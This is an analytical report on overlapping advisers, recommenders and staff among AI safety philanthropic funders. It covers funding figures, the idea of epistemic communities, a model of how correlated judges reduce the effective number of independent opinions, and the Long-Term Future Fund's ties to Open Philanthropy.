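# Shared advisers, recommenders and staff among AI safety funders

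## Who funds AI safety and who makes the decisions

AI safety is research, policy work and training meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. AI companies employ some of the people who do this work. Most of the others, who work independently or at nonprofit research groups and policy institutes, depend on philanthropic grants. About a dozen funders supply most of that money.

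Many of the people who choose the grants have worked for more than one of these funders, sometimes at the same time, and some make decisions for one while advising another. A group that applies to several funders may therefore have the same person judge it twice. The field might have a dozen separate opinions about what deserves money or far fewer, depending on who holds which roles and how much money each role controls.

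### The funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest for grant seekers and donors, profiles thirteen funders. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is by far the largest. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) said the new name was part of a plan to work for many more donors, and turned its programme areas into funds that outsiders can pay into. Good Ventures still supplies most of the money, which goes to about a dozen causes, including AI safety.

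Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors and also runs some funds of its own. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, makes AI grants for work on preventing misuse, on cooperation between advanced AI systems and on the welfare of AI systems.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised grant rounds since 2019, at first only for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. In July 2026, Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a similar platform open to any number of donors. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong.

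The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants from pooled donations from 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026. It began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor. Manifund, which publishes the bulletin, is also a funder. Since 2023 it has run a website where anyone can read project proposals and grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. JueYan Zhang, formerly of the asset manager BlackRock, founded it in 2023, and it has about one full-time staff member.

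Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, mostly funds academic research. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, has promised grants for what it calls AI resilience but had not published a list of them by November 2026.

The bulletin's remaining rows cover the Astralis Foundation, a British and Swedish pool of more than a dozen donors; BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026; and the GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026.

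### How much each one moves

The table uses Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents working on AI safety, including a share of operations staff. The totals are rounded sums of these figures.

| Funder | Moved in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
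| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | $10M | 2 |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 |
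| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | 140 |

These numbers vary widely in quality. The 2025 figures for Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund come from published grant lists. Most of the 2026 column is plans and guesses. Manifund extrapolated the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from a June statement that the foundation was finalising $130 million in grants. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all of its interests, including animal welfare. Both figures for the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the 2026 figure for Schmidt Sciences are estimates. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. Longview's running total grew from $89 million to $266 million over half a year, and a late-July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) doubled that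 growth to get about $350 million.

Coefficient's own $1 billion figure is also a forecast, though a firmer one. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected AI grants of roughly that size from Good Ventures alone. By September, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported that staff had committed $352 million in August, about as much as in all of 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion. The total overstates what grantees will receive in 2026 because some commitments cover several years, such as a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress.

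Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund sends part of its money through Manifund. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's last money went into the first Lightcone Commons round, so it is probably counted in both rows. Manifund judges that the double counting does not change the overall picture, which seems right given the amounts involved.

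On these figures, Coefficient Giving moved 72% of the listed total in 2025 and will move about 54% in 2026. The 2025 share is fairly reliable, since using Coefficient's own count of $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building only lowers it to 69%. The 2026 share is less certain. It rises to 62% without the OpenAI Foundation and falls to 50% if Longview moves $350 million.

The drop from 72% to 54% partly reflects diversification, but less of the new money comes from new people than the table suggests. Moskovitz, whose foundation backs Coefficient, also funds $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he joined the first round of Lightcone Commons. The July bulletin's compiler also noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. Large gifts from staff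 of AI companies may change that.

### Why links to Coefficient weigh more

The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund together gave $7 million in 2025, a little over 1% of the listed total, so even if they had shared every decision-maker, the overlap would have affected only that share of the money. If Coefficient's staff had decided differently on a tenth of their grants, they would have moved more money than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave all year.

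Muehlhauser, who manages one of Coefficient's AI teams, told applicants that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and might well move more than $100 million. The Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund together moved about $30 million in 2025.

Muehlhauser noted that some groups Coefficient rates highly still have gaps in their budgets because they want a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer. A second funder is most valuable to such a group if it would keep funding the group after Coefficient changed its mind. A funder that relies on Coefficient's former staff, or on its opinion, offers less of that protection than one would expect from a separate organization.

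The number and size of grants matter as well as the total dollars. Through 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, while Coefficient's two relevant funds list 232 grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. Someone who wants $30,000 to try out a research idea deals mostly with the small funders, so a manager shared by two of them can matter more to that person than any decision at Coefficient.

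### The people who decide

A program officer is a salaried foundation employee who investigates and proposes grants. Coefficient Giving relies mainly on program officers, though its staff often call them "grantmakers". They handle incoming proposals, renew and enlarge earlier grants, and increasingly decide that an organisation should exist and then look for a founder. Coefficient has also shortened its approval process, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

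A fund manager, often working part-time, decides which grants to make from a pool of other people's donations. The Long-Term Future Fund chose part-time managers deliberately. *Closing the LTFF*, which announced the fund's end, describes it as relying on people who spent most of their working time on research, policy or running organisations, the same work they wanted grantees to do. The managers therefore knew the work first-hand, but they also nearly always had another job in the same small field, so a fund built this way will tend to produce links to other funders even if nobody seeks them.

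A recommender is someone the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses for one round to recommend how to divide its money. Twelve people did this in 2025, and the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations from that round. The fund's procedure, the S-Process, turns recommenders' estimates of the value of each additional dollar into grants. Tallinn, as the funder, set how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts.

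Lightcone Commons calls the equivalent person an evaluator, but several funders can follow the same evaluator, so no single donor's budget limits an evaluator's influence. Habryka (2026) explained at the launch, in *Lightcone Commons*, that evaluators also earn 2% of the money funders direct through them. Fifteen people had agreed to serve by November 2026. The staff column in the table omits both these evaluators and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, so it shows little about who does the judging at these two funders.

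A regrantor receives a budget from a funder and makes grants on their own judgement. Manifund reports 22 regrantors and $5.1 million paid out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has around 40, called Speculators, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, a Speculator's budget later grows or shrinks depending on how much recommenders in the S-Process value their grants. Although Speculators make grants independently, they therefore have an incentive to fund what the next set of recommenders will like.

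A donor adviser tells wealthy donors where to give but does not own the money. Longview is the main example. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient was also advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. Coefficient therefore influences some donations that the table lists under other funders or omits, and outsiders cannot tell how much money this involves.

### Kinds of link

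Five kinds of link connect these funders. Depending on the kind, two funders may share a grant evaluator or a way of evaluating grants, or one may pass information or only money to the other.

- A dual role is a decision-making or advisory position at two funders at the same time. When Lightcone Commons launched, Caleb Parikh headed the Long-Term Future Fund and was also managing director of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a smaller funder that grew out of it.
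- A move takes someone from one funder to another. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.
- An advisory seat is the weaker form of dual role, since an adviser can argue for a grant but cannot approve it. JueYan Zhang runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme.
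- A shared pool lets funders read the same applications or the same evaluations. Lightcone Commons imported live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, from Manifund and from grantmaking.ai, a small grant programme that Manifund houses.
- One funder can pay another's costs. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy*, a list of its grants to that organisation, includes $15,961,273 in general support from October 2024.

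Temporary posts can make it hard to tell whether someone held two roles at once or moved from one to the other. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, mentions taking part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times before becoming an evaluator for the new platform. A recommender serves for one round, so the two positions may never have overlapped, but Mowshowitz's opinions guided money at both the fund and the platform.

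The last two kinds of link, shared applications and payments, don't require funders to have anyone in common. Two funders can read the same application and disagree about it, but if it leaves out something important, both will probably miss it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support (October 2024)* (2024), the grant to Longview was for operational costs, so it supported the people who advise donors without choosing what they recommend. Money can also pass through one funder to another's grantees. *July 2021*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021), records $675,000 that came from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers then decided where their fund's money went.

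## What would make several funders a single epistemic community

A manager shared by several funders matters to applicants only if the overlap changes which projects get money. Rosters don't show whether it does, since colleagues at one funder may disagree about nearly everything, and people at different funders who have never met may back the same projects because they came into the field by the same route. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for experts who work in separate organisations but think enough alike to push for similar outcomes.

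### Haas's four elements

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening paper of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, wanted to explain why governments with different interests sometimes settle on the same policy, for instance on the ozone layer. Haas's answer was that officials who don't understand a technical problem turn to specialists, and that specialists in several countries may give matching advice because they belong to one network. Such a network is an epistemic community if its members have recognised expertise in a field and share four things. Among grantmakers, these would look roughly like this:

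- Members share values that give them a reason to act. Grantmakers would agree, say, that preventing a catastrophe from AI deserves money ahead of most other causes.
- They share beliefs about causes. Grantmakers would agree on which work lowers the risk, for example that safety research inside AI companies does more to prevent harm than to speed the companies up.
- They share standards of evidence. A reference from a trusted researcher or a rough estimate of impact might persuade all of them, where a university panel would look for peer-reviewed papers.
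- They share a practical aim, which Haas calls a common policy enterprise. Grantmakers would see themselves as building one field and would direct their grants at the same set of problems.

Haas requires all of these elements together. Members of an interest group want the same outcome but need not agree about causes. Members of a profession share methods and a way of explaining things but not a set of values. Economists as a whole are therefore a profession, while Keynesians could be an epistemic community. By the same reasoning, two foundations are only allies if they both fear an AI catastrophe but disagree about whether research inside AI companies helps, and an applicant rejected by one still has a real second chance at the other.

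The concept needs some adjusting to fit philanthropy, because Haas's experts advised officials who held the power, whereas many AI safety grantmakers make the funding decisions themselves, or nearly do. The closest equivalents of Haas's officials are the large donors, such as Moskovitz and Tallinn, who rely on specialists in a field where outcomes are hard to check. For these donors, the question is whether they all take advice from the same specialists.

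Members of such a community can also disagree a good deal. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who shaped nuclear arms control were several factions with common ground against outside rivals. Public arguments between funders therefore don't show that they belong to separate communities, and funders in the same community won't necessarily make the same grants. It is unclear how much funders must share to count as one community, and later work offers limited help. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the idea had hardly developed since 1992 and that most researchers had applied it narrowly to groups of scientists.

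### The study of an "AI safety epistemic community"

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) used the concept to judge when people who work in AI are likely to sway companies and governments. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". These groups had formed around effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority.

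Ahmed and colleagues asked which social, intellectual and organisational practices keep the community going. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, listed the four sites they studied when it announced a talk on the work: web forums and career advice (treated as one site), forecasting of AI progress, AI safety research papers, and prize competitions. The forums and career advice draw people in and suggest which careers they should pursue. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography that found close-knit networks, shared jargon, and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

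The study discusses money mainly as something that helped the community grow. Ahmed said in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that the project began in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried's new philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, was about to give an already tight-knit community a large boost. Some computer science professors used its grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of the money as just another grant.

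None of the four sites Ahmed and colleagues studied is a place where funders decide on applications, though prize competitions come close, since judges award money there too. Their definition of an epistemic community is also looser than Haas's. Members must share values and methods of producing knowledge, but there is no separate requirement that they agree about causes or pursue one practical aim. The study supports the idea that many people in AI safety, presumably including many grantmakers, come from one intellectual culture, but it doesn't show how often two of those grantmakers would disagree about an application.

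The culture may also be less uniform than it looks from outside. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with experts in the field. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewers found more opposition to the standard views than they had expected. The sample is small, and the interviews, like the argument in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, concern the field's researchers more than its funders.

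### What sociologists learned from shared directors

Sociologists have studied a similar problem for much longer in their research on interlocks, which exist when someone from one company sits on the board of another. Directors' names are public, so researchers could count interlocks easily, and many took the counts to show how corporate power was structured. *What Do Interlocks Do?*, Mark Mizruchi's 1996 review of this research, covered the causes and consequences of interlocks and addressed what Mizruchi called the "so what?" question. Showing that a shared director changes how either company behaves is much harder than showing that the companies share one.

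Board interlocks seem to have mattered in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Chu and Davis (2016) describe a densely connected network through which information and business practices spread quickly. An LSE blog article explains how the network also spread opinions. A member of the "inner circle", the directors who sat on many boards, would notice a promising newcomer, sponsor them for more seats and nudge them towards the appropriate corporate and political views. The newcomer would later do the same for others.

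In the 2000s companies stopped favouring directors who already had many connections, and the inner circle of people who sat on several boards disappeared. Chu and Davis revisited three classic studies, on the spread of corporate policies, the political unity of executives and the socialisation of elites, and found that their conclusions no longer held. A director shared by two companies looks the same on a roster from 1970 as on one from 2010, so nobody can assume that a shared person has any particular effect on AI safety funders. It is still worth checking whether a few well-connected people help newcomers into jobs, as the inner circle once did, because this sponsorship could make funders think alike even if nobody ever worked for two of them at once.

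The main difficulty is that funders may hire the same person because they already agree. Suppose a fund manager moves to a second funder, and the two funders then make similar grants. The manager may have brought their opinions with them, or the second funder may have chosen this manager because its staff already held those opinions. In the latter case, any other successful candidate would have made much the same grants.

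Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion is the influence people have on each other once they have ties. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed that data on people's ties and behavior generally can't separate the two, unless the researcher makes strong assumptions or has measured the traits that matter. They also proved that a causal effect can't be identified from an asymmetry in which A seems to follow B more than B follows A.

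*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both were recently injured. Their injuries also make them gain weight, and an observer who didn't know about the injuries might conclude that one friend had influenced the other. The paper notes the further complication that people with ties often share surroundings. All AI safety funders see the same new models come out. If several start paying for cybersecurity work in the same month, they may simply have read the same news.

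One way around this is to look at what happens after a link ends by accident. *Interpreting Corporate Interlocks from Broken Ties* looked at interlocks that ended because a director died or retired. Two companies had a reason to replace the link if they had been using the director to coordinate, but could let it lapse if it was incidental. The same reasoning applies to funders when someone they share leaves for reasons unrelated to grants.

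### The effective number of judges

One can calculate the loss of accuracy when judges think alike without knowing why they do. Suppose that *n* judges each estimate the value of a grant, and that each estimate is the true value plus an error. Every error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*. At *r* = 0 their errors are unrelated, and at *r* = 1 they all make the same error.

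Now take the average of the *n* estimates. The variance of its error contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances that average *r*σ², all divided by *n*²:

variance = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* fully independent judges has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges who would do as well as the actual group:

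*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the effective number of judges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve recommenders in 2025, so twelve is a realistic panel size.

| Error correlation *r* | 12 judges | 24 judges | Ceiling (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 24 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

With a modest correlation of 0.2, twelve judges are equivalent to 3.75 independent ones, and doubling the panel adds only about half a judge. The effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, no matter how many people join. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives similar limits for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution.

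Drawing judges from separate organisations doesn't guarantee a low *r*. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli 2026) tested nine language models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about the logical relation between two sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same average accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. These judges were language models, so the 0.39 figure doesn't carry over to grantmakers.

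There seems to be no published estimate of *r* for AI safety funders, and it would be hard to produce one. Cooke and Kallen measured it for human experts on a technical panel. They took questions with known answers, recorded whether each expert had guessed too high or too low, and correlated the results. The results were positively correlated for all the experts. The same method can't be used for AI safety funders because nobody has a list of AI safety grants with known true values.

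The formula also assumes that someone averages the judges' estimates, which fits a panel better than a set of separate funders. An applicant who approaches two funders needs only one of them to say yes. Suppose each funder mistakenly rejects half of the good projects it sees. If their mistakes are independent, 25% of good projects are rejected by both. That share rises to 37.5% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 50% at a correlation of 1, where the second funder accepts none of the good projects that the first rejected.

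### What a person carries from one funder to another

People who work for two funders can carry information, beliefs, personal loyalties and financial interests from one to the other, and each shows up differently in the grants.

Information is the least worrying thing for two funders to share. A shared manager who knows that an applicant missed every deadline on an earlier grant makes both funders better informed, but any error in the manager's information also reaches both. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how someone should combine the opinions of experts who share information. A donor who counts two such experts as independent confirmations will be too confident. If the two funders share only information, they should agree most on applicants the shared person knows something about.

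Beliefs about what works affect every application, including those from strangers. A manager who thinks policy research achieves little will mark it down at both funders without knowing the applicants. Beliefs also last longer than a job, so a former employee can go on applying them years later, when staff lists don't show a link.

Loyalty to friends, former colleagues or an old employer leads grantmakers to favour particular people, whatever kind of work they do. A financial stake in an organisation can likewise lead them to favour it. The way a funder pays its judges can also create a financial interest. Lightcone Commons evaluators, for example, earn a share of the money that funders direct through them, which gives them a reason to attract followers. People don't always follow their interests, though. Haas describes company-employed atmospheric scientists who stuck to their scientific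 beliefs about the ozone layer even when these conflicted with their employers' immediate economic needs.

Disclosure and recusal, the usual safeguards, can limit the effect of loyalties and financial interests. They do little about beliefs, because nobody recuses themselves from an application for having a view about policy research. If funders are alike because they share beliefs, two of them could follow flawless conflict-of-interest policies and still turn down the same good projects.

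### When agreement comes from good evidence

Experts often agree because the evidence is good. Doctors agree that smoking causes lung cancer, and a second doctor's opinion is no less sound if both went to the same medical school. Similarly, two funders may support the same research group because it does excellent work. The formula allows for this because *r* is the correlation between errors, not between opinions. Judges who are all nearly right will agree closely whatever *r* is.

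Funders can check their decisions by looking at how the grants turned out, but this is slow. In AI safety it is also only partly possible, because the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence of whether a particular grant helped prevent one. They can also check shorter-term results, such as whether a grantee finished the research and whether anyone used it. But reviewers who share the standards of the people who made the grants may overlook the same faults.

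Comparing funders with outsiders is a better test of whether their agreement comes from the evidence. If competent people with a different training read the same applications and reach the same conclusions, the evidence probably explains the agreement. Comparing easy cases with hard ones also helps. Agreement based on evidence should weaken where the evidence is thin, for instance on a new organisation with no track record. Near-unanimity about such an applicant points to shared assumptions, or to judges who have talked to each other.

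Another sign is how people respond when evidence contradicts their causal beliefs. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. But Haas also wrote that institutional ties and informal networks discourage members from recanting beliefs their colleagues share. A grantmaker whose next job may be at another funder in the same small field has a practical reason, as well as any social one, to be careful about dissent.

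### Three tests

Rosters and job histories can show whether the same people make decisions at several funders, provided that one considers how much power each person has. A shared adviser is weaker evidence than a shared manager, and a shared member of a twelve-person panel is weaker evidence than one of two people who sign off on grants. The amount of money being decided on matters too.

One test is whether the funders choose the same grants. Published grant lists allow a comparison, but some overlap would occur by chance. If one funder picked 100 organisations at random from a pool of 300, and another picked 60, they would have about 20 in common. Real funders will share more than that even if they judge independently, since some organisations are plainly better than others. Low overlap can also mislead, because a funder may like a project but not support it once another funder has. Rejections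 would be the best evidence of shared blind spots, but funders rarely publish them.

*Does one funder's decision change another's?* This question is the closest to what an applicant wants to know and the hardest to answer. Haas recommended tracing what members of a community did and when, comparing the periods before and after they became active, and looking for outcomes that would have been possible without them. For funders, the most direct evidence is either a rule that ties one grant to another, such as a matching offer, or an account by someone who was there. Dates alone are weak evidence, since two funders may be reacting to the same event. A shared manager's departure can be better evidence. If the two funders go on making the same choices, the manager was probably not the reason for them, unless whoever hired the replacement was looking for the same opinions.

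## The Long-Term Future Fund: managers shared with other funders

The Long-Term Future Fund gave out far less money than Coefficient Giving, but its managers wrote about their decisions unusually openly. An employee of Open Philanthropy chaired the fund for about two and a half years. The two organisations then set out to separate, and staff on both sides explained why. Their posts and answers to readers are some of the best evidence available on what happens when two funders share a manager.

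### Built on Open Philanthropy's judgement

Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, was the fund's first manager and initially ran it alone. The Centre for Effective Altruism launched the fund in February 2017 as one of four EA Funds, and Beckstead also ran the one for building the effective altruism movement. The movement-building fund could make grants to the Centre, of which Beckstead was a trustee.

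According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017), the Centre deliberately chose all of the first managers from the staff of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. It trusted these organisations' evaluations most, so it thought a donation would be well spent even if it only added to Open Philanthropy's giving. Their staff also knew which grants Open Philanthropy was planning and could look for gaps. Knowing these plans can help a manager avoid duplicating grants, but a manager who shares Open Philanthropy's opinions will tend to repeat its choices. The Centre admitted that it might be losing the benefit of more varied perspectives, and imagined that one day anyone in the movement could run a fund and compete for donations.

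By April 2018 Beckstead had made one grant from the fund, of about $14,000, and more than $1 million was unspent. Later that year the Centre for Effective Altruism handed the fund to a team of five and kept Beckstead as an adviser. Its reasons, given in *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, included more diverse perspectives and a wider set of personal networks in which to find grantees. Oliver Habryka, who later started Lightcone Commons, and Matt Wage both joined the fund then. Wage became chair the next year, according to the Centre's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019).

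By December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund had five volunteer managers: Wage, Habryka, Helen Toner, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. Beckstead and Nicole Ross advised them. Open Philanthropy's link to the fund had weakened. An Open Philanthropy employee had once made every decision, but by then its employee could only argue for or against a grant.

### The 2021 appointments

The link grew stronger again in early 2021, when EA Funds reappointed its teams. It invited applications privately, through its managers, trustees and advisers, and received 66 from new candidates. Beckstead and Claire Zabel, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, made the appointments with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Jonas Vollmer, then the head of EA Funds. Instead of taking the tests, candidates could submit a suitable existing work sample, such as one written for an application to Open Philanthropy.

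The committee worried that relying on informal references would create an echo chamber, so in most cases at least two reviewers graded work samples without knowing whose they were. Candidates recommended by EA Funds' own contacts did better on these tests than those suggested by other applicants or community members. This is some evidence that the network found able people, but one would also see this result if the contacts and the graders had the same idea of what good reasoning about grants looks like, and anonymous grading can't correct for that.

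EA Funds had also said it would help to choose managers who didn't already control other money, for instance as program officers at a large foundation. Bergal, whom the committee made chair, had just accepted a job at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds announced the job and the appointment together and said it expected the benefits of the dual role to outweigh the downsides, but didn't specify either.

EA Funds hoped that guest managers would widen the range of viewpoints, and it used the role to try out future managers. Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Evan Hubinger joined for the first round. In 2023 the guests were Eth and four others, including a doctoral student, a magazine editor and the head of a lobbying group. But because guests tended to be less experienced, EA Funds expected the regular managers to re-evaluate the guests' recommendations before deciding, so a guest with an unusual opinion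 still had to persuade the regular managers.

### Two chairs with one supervisor

Bergal started at Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after becoming chair. Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supports the effective altruism community, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Both worked on its team for growing the longtermist community under Zabel, who had helped to appoint them as fund managers. Zabel also sat on the board of the Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity that EA Funds legally belonged to, and met regularly with Caleb Parikh, Vollmer's successor as head of EA Funds. EA Funds disclosed in August 2023 that Zabel advised Parikh on day-to-day matters as well as strategy.

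Open Philanthropy also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year. In 2022 it supplied 40% of the donations to the Long-Term Future Fund and 84% of those to the Infrastructure Fund, according to a fundraising appeal by Parikh and the fund manager Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch (2023). Those shares come to roughly $3 million and $8.4 million. One Open Philanthropy grant to the Infrastructure Fund was for $4,929,000.

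Parikh pointed out that most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money had come from other donors, that Open Philanthropy's grants had few conditions, and that the organisation as a whole saw little of what the funds did. Bergal and Daniel, however, saw a great deal of it. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session introduced by Zhang (2023), one of the fund's managers explained that a single manager evaluated the vast majority of applications and the chair then checked the result. As chair, Bergal therefore had a hand in nearly every decision, a far larger role than one vote on a committee of five would have given.

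### How far the fund followed Open Philanthropy

Some of Open Philanthropy's influence on the fund was explicit. Zhang recalled that in 2021 and 2022 the fund was to some degree trying to adopt a "shared longtermist bar", and in practice pegged its bar to Open Philanthropy's. A bar is the least value per dollar that a funder will accept. Two funders with the same bar can still rank projects differently, but both will reject a project that they agree falls slightly below it. The applicant would have a better chance if one funder's bar were lower.

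Open Philanthropy gave money to the fund but didn't want to pay for the same organisation twice, both directly and through the fund. One manager explained that the fund therefore did less evaluation of organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported. Applications from individuals were unaffected. Low overlap between the two funders' grant lists is therefore weak evidence that they judged independently.

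The same manager gave Open Philanthropy's evaluations little weight in general but spent less time checking for certain risks, such as harm to reputations, when Open Philanthropy had already funded a project. If Open Philanthropy had missed a problem of this kind, the fund would probably have missed it too. Their errors would have been correlated in this way even if the funders had shared no staff.

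According to Parikh, fund managers had argued in several conversations for giving Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either Parikh or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds thought necessary. So at least some of the deference came from the managers themselves. They may have felt dependent on Open Philanthropy's money, or they may have respected its judgement, as the Centre had in 2017, and replacing the chair would do little to change either.

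There is also evidence that the fund acted independently of Open Philanthropy. One manager had "many disagreements" with Open Philanthropy's funding decisions. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker familiar with the fund's applications, evidently Bergal, estimated the overlap between the fund's higher-rated applicants and applicants to Open Philanthropy's programmes at around 10%. If that is right, the fund mostly reached people whom Open Philanthropy had never considered and who might otherwise have had no route to funding.

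The dual role was also of limited use for passing on applications, because Open Philanthropy didn't want to commit to evaluating good projects that the fund couldn't afford. Zhang attributed some of the fund's past problems to Bergal's uncertainty about whether an hour was better spent on the fund or on the Open Philanthropy job. A shared manager who has too little time for a small funder can make it less effective, even without changing its opinions.

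The fund shared people with at least one funder besides Open Philanthropy. Zhang thought that Lightspeed Grants, a programme Habryka was running in 2023, shared a number of applicants and evaluators with the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's link to Habryka's projects lasted longer than its link to Open Philanthropy.

### The 2023 separation

The FTX Future Fund, briefly one of the field's largest funders, shut down when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Parikh and Open Philanthropy then both became keener on having a visibly independent grantmaker. Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the first steps in 2023.

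Parikh hoped that small projects would rely less on one funder, and that people would be more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy if doing so no longer put their other source of money at risk. EA Funds could also pursue ideas that Open Philanthropy found unpromising. Each organisation also wanted protection from damage the other might cause. Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to guard against its own potential blind spots while keeping most of its support for the projects it thought best.

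Daniel stepped down as chair on 2 August 2023, and Bergal was due to step down in October. Parikh began meeting a board member who didn't work at Open Philanthropy. Instead of a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that others gave over the next six months, up to $3.5 million for each fund. A fund therefore needed $1.75 million from other donors to receive the full match.

Open Philanthropy would not match donors who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel explained that matching such donors might make the funds more dependent on the existing major donors, when the aim was to reduce that dependence. The rule also excluded the few donors who could have replaced Open Philanthropy on their own, though they could still give without a match.

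| | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Donations in 2022 | $7.4M | $10M |
| Open Philanthropy's share of them | 40% | 84% |
| Raised from others by 13 September 2023 | $1.1M | $0.5M |
| Match used by 21 December 2023 | $3.5M (all) | $1.3M |

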